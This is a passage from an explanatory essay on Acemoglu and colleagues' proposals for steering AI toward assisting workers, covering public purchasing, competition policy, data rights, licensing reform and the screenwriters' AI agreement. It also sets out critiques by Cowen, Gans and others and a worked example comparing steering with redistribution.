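Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions, including changing the tax code and using public spending on health care and education, two sectors that together make up about a quarter of the American economy. Government insurance pays for 43% of health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Officials could therefore ask for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and Medicare could pay for care that nurse practitioners give with the help of AI.

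Governments can spread a technology quickly. A 2009 US law rewarded hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, and the share with such records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But many doctors complain that electronic records gave them more paperwork, so buyers of AI tools also need to test whether a tool improves the work.

Few officials could judge that now, so the economists also propose a federal AI unit to advise other agencies. It would have to compete for staff with industry, which hired close to 70% of Americans with new AI doctorates in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

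Grants could fund research on how people and AI make decisions together, a topic companies have less reason to study. Federal agencies spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. That could pay for many careful trials of how AI tools affect workers, but it is far too little to change what the largest companies build.

The economists would also have agencies run prize competitions instead of choosing one supplier and telling it what to make. China subsidises many rival firms in this way, and most of them fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States. A prize also needs a clear target, and it is easier to measure how many patients a clinic treats than whether its nurses' skills have become more valuable.

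### Competition, data and licences

The case for stricter competition policy is that a few dominant companies set the direction for everyone else. If regulators blocked more mergers, start-ups would have less reason to build whatever the large companies want to buy. In the essay that Huxiu translated, Acemoglu also proposes a tax on digital advertising to weaken the dominant companies' business model.

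Cowen doubts that AI has a monopoly problem, since many American firms already use cheap open models, often Chinese ones. Acemoglu sees a roughly 30% chance that AI's profits will go mainly to chip makers or application developers instead of the companies that build the models, though he admits he made the number up. More competition may not help workers, because if employers mostly want automation, competing developers will sell it to them more cheaply.

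Acemoglu and colleagues also want to give people more control over AI trained on their work. An employee who teaches a system to do a job may be training a replacement and usually gets nothing for it. The July essay proposes markets in which experts could create and sell high-quality data. But an employer may need only a few experts to sell their data, and the rest would lose their advantage without being paid. If skilled customer support agents could refuse to share the chats an AI assistant learns from, they might protect their pay but hurt beginners.

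Looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners, paralegals and junior tradespeople use AI to take on work that the law reserves for others. Research generally finds that licensing raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. This proposal has some of the best evidence of the nine, but it would lower the pay of some experts, who will resist. The American Medical Association has opposed wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades. The change also helps only if the tools are good enough to keep patients safe.

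### The screenwriters' agreement

The remaining proposal is to give workers more say in how employers use AI. Acemoglu and colleagues want unions and other groups to press for this. They also want health and safety rules to cover intrusive monitoring. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, used AI to watch employees in Colombia through cameras in their homes. The system sent managers pictures of people who ate at their desks or looked at their phones.

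In September 2023, the Writers Guild of America ended a 148-day strike with a contract that gave Hollywood screenwriters more say over how AI is used. Studios can't treat AI as a writer or its output as source material. This protects writers' pay and credit, because a writer who adapts existing material can receive less of both than one who writes an original script. Studios can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio consents. A studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them was generated by AI. The two sides left open whether companies may train AI on scripts.

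These terms remove one way for studios to profit from AI at writers' expense but still allow uses that writers find helpful. No official had to decide which tools were good for workers. But the agreement doesn't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers. Television work shrank after the strike as studios ordered fewer series, so it is hard to tell from employment figures whether the AI terms helped. The writers also had a union that could stop production, and few other private-sector workers in America have a union.

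### Can officials know which tools will help?

Critics on the right and left find the programme unconvincing. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that planners lack the knowledge to pick technologies. It gives the example of cash machines, which people expected to eliminate bank tellers. The machines instead made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defends Acemoglu but calls his proposals too vague.

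Gans criticizes the nine policies using the economists' own example of an AI tool for teachers. The economists expect the tool to make teaching more sophisticated, but Gans says it might also let people with less training teach. Gans also argues that a case for intervention should start with something the market fails to price, such as pollution, and finds no clear link between such a failure and most of the policies.

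That criticism is fair for the proposals on government expertise and prizes. It is less fair for taxes, because Congress could reduce the difference in rates, which is a specific distortion, without predicting what any tool will do. Licensing reform and workers' bargaining don't depend on such predictions either. Public purchasing does, and the obvious safeguard would be to run trials before a national rollout.

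Cowen also pointed out that thousands of organisations use the same general-purpose AI in their own ways, and asked whether a regulator would have to inspect each use and decide whether it helps workers. Acemoglu said he had never wanted such a regulator. He thinks change has to start with the aspirations of entrepreneurs and technology companies, and that public policy should support it.

This answers Cowen's objection but is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's theory. If inventors follow profits, new aspirations will not change much while replacing people is more profitable, so policy would have to do more than support those aspirations. Policy could still influence the applications that firms build from general models, because a hospital, for example, chooses between specific products even if both run on the same model.

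### The cost of holding back automation

Automation has raised living standards for two centuries, so limiting it could be expensive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate a tiny cost because their tax would stop only machines that save little. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation benefits workers only if it vastly outperforms them, which also supports discouraging mediocre automation.

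But that estimate comes from a model in which machines don't improve. An AI system that saves 5% today may save 50% in three years, partly because its developers learned from how firms used it. Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that most of the gain from past automation came from such later improvements. Taxing AI that saves little today could delay much larger gains, so the tax is riskier for AI than for a mature machine.

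Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a related argument by Gans, that nobody can assess AI's effect on workers without using it in real markets, so slowing its use would also slow learning. But he says this depends on whether people can undo the harm. A firm can switch off a program in a day, but if it stops training beginners for five years, it can't quickly replace the experts they would have become.

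Acemoglu and Gans debated steering AI again in October 2026, this time over AI systems that break into computers. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects to Acemoglu's idea of confining AI to safe uses because it would leave experiments to a few organisations. Acemoglu also makes an argument that applies to jobs as well, that if AI will change society as much as its makers claim, democratic institutions should help decide its direction. Gans agrees that people in AI laboratories already impose their preferences on everyone else when they choose what to train models to do. On that view, AI is already being steered, and the dispute is about who should steer it.

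### Would other countries automate anyway?

If an American factory doesn't automate jobs that its foreign rivals have automated, it may lose its customers, and then its workers lose their jobs anyway. This is a serious objection to a broad tax on automation in traded goods. The objection is weaker for hospitals, schools and building sites, which mostly don't compete with foreign ones. Lower taxes on labour would make American firms more competitive.

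Countries may also automate in different ways. Acemoglu told Cowen that China is doing more than the United States with AI models built for specific fields, which he considers the more promising approach. He also worries that rivalry between the two countries, and between AI companies, pushes everyone toward the largest general models. Governments can't easily reduce that pressure alone.

### Steering or sharing the gains

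Even if steering works, it might be better to let firms automate and then share the proceeds. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is worth more where the safety net redistributes income inefficiently.

Suppose a country can develop one of two technologies. One assists workers, raising their income by $40 and owners' income by $30. The other replaces workers, lowering their income by $50 and raising owners' by $150. The replacing technology adds more in total, and workers would do equally well under it if owners transferred $90 to them. If taxes and administration waste 40 cents for every dollar that reaches workers, the transfer costs owners $126 and leaves them with $24. That is less than the $30 they would gain from the assisting technology, so the assisting technology is better. If the waste is only 10 cents, owners keep $51 and the replacing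 technology is better.

Now suppose the replacing technology improves until owners gain $400 and workers lose $100. Even with the less efficient safety net, owners could bring workers up to the same $40 gain and still keep $204. Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point governments should rely more on redistribution. Inventors should then aim more at human well-being and less at making workers productive.

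The weakness of redistribution is political, because owners who gain $400 have more money to resist taxes and nothing guarantees that they will share the gain. People who keep valuable skills can bargain for themselves, which is a strong reason not to rely on transfers alone. There is better evidence that higher minimum wages and stronger unions reduce wage inequality than there is for steering, but these policies can't preserve demand for a skill that AI supplies almost for free. Tawil, in a Carnegie Endowment paper, suggests testing practical training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a worse job. These would help whichever forecast of AI turns out to be right.

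How much steering can achieve may depend on how fast AI advances. American hospitals took most of a decade to adopt electronic records, even with government money. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, research grants awarded now would have little time to change which tools firms use. Acemoglu and colleagues, who think AGI is distant, reply that its expected arrival can become an excuse to avoid almost any other long-term investment. They would prepare for several possible futures. But if AI advances as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, cash can reach people much sooner than new kinds of jobs can. In 2020, the US government began sending payments to most households within weeks of Congress approving them.
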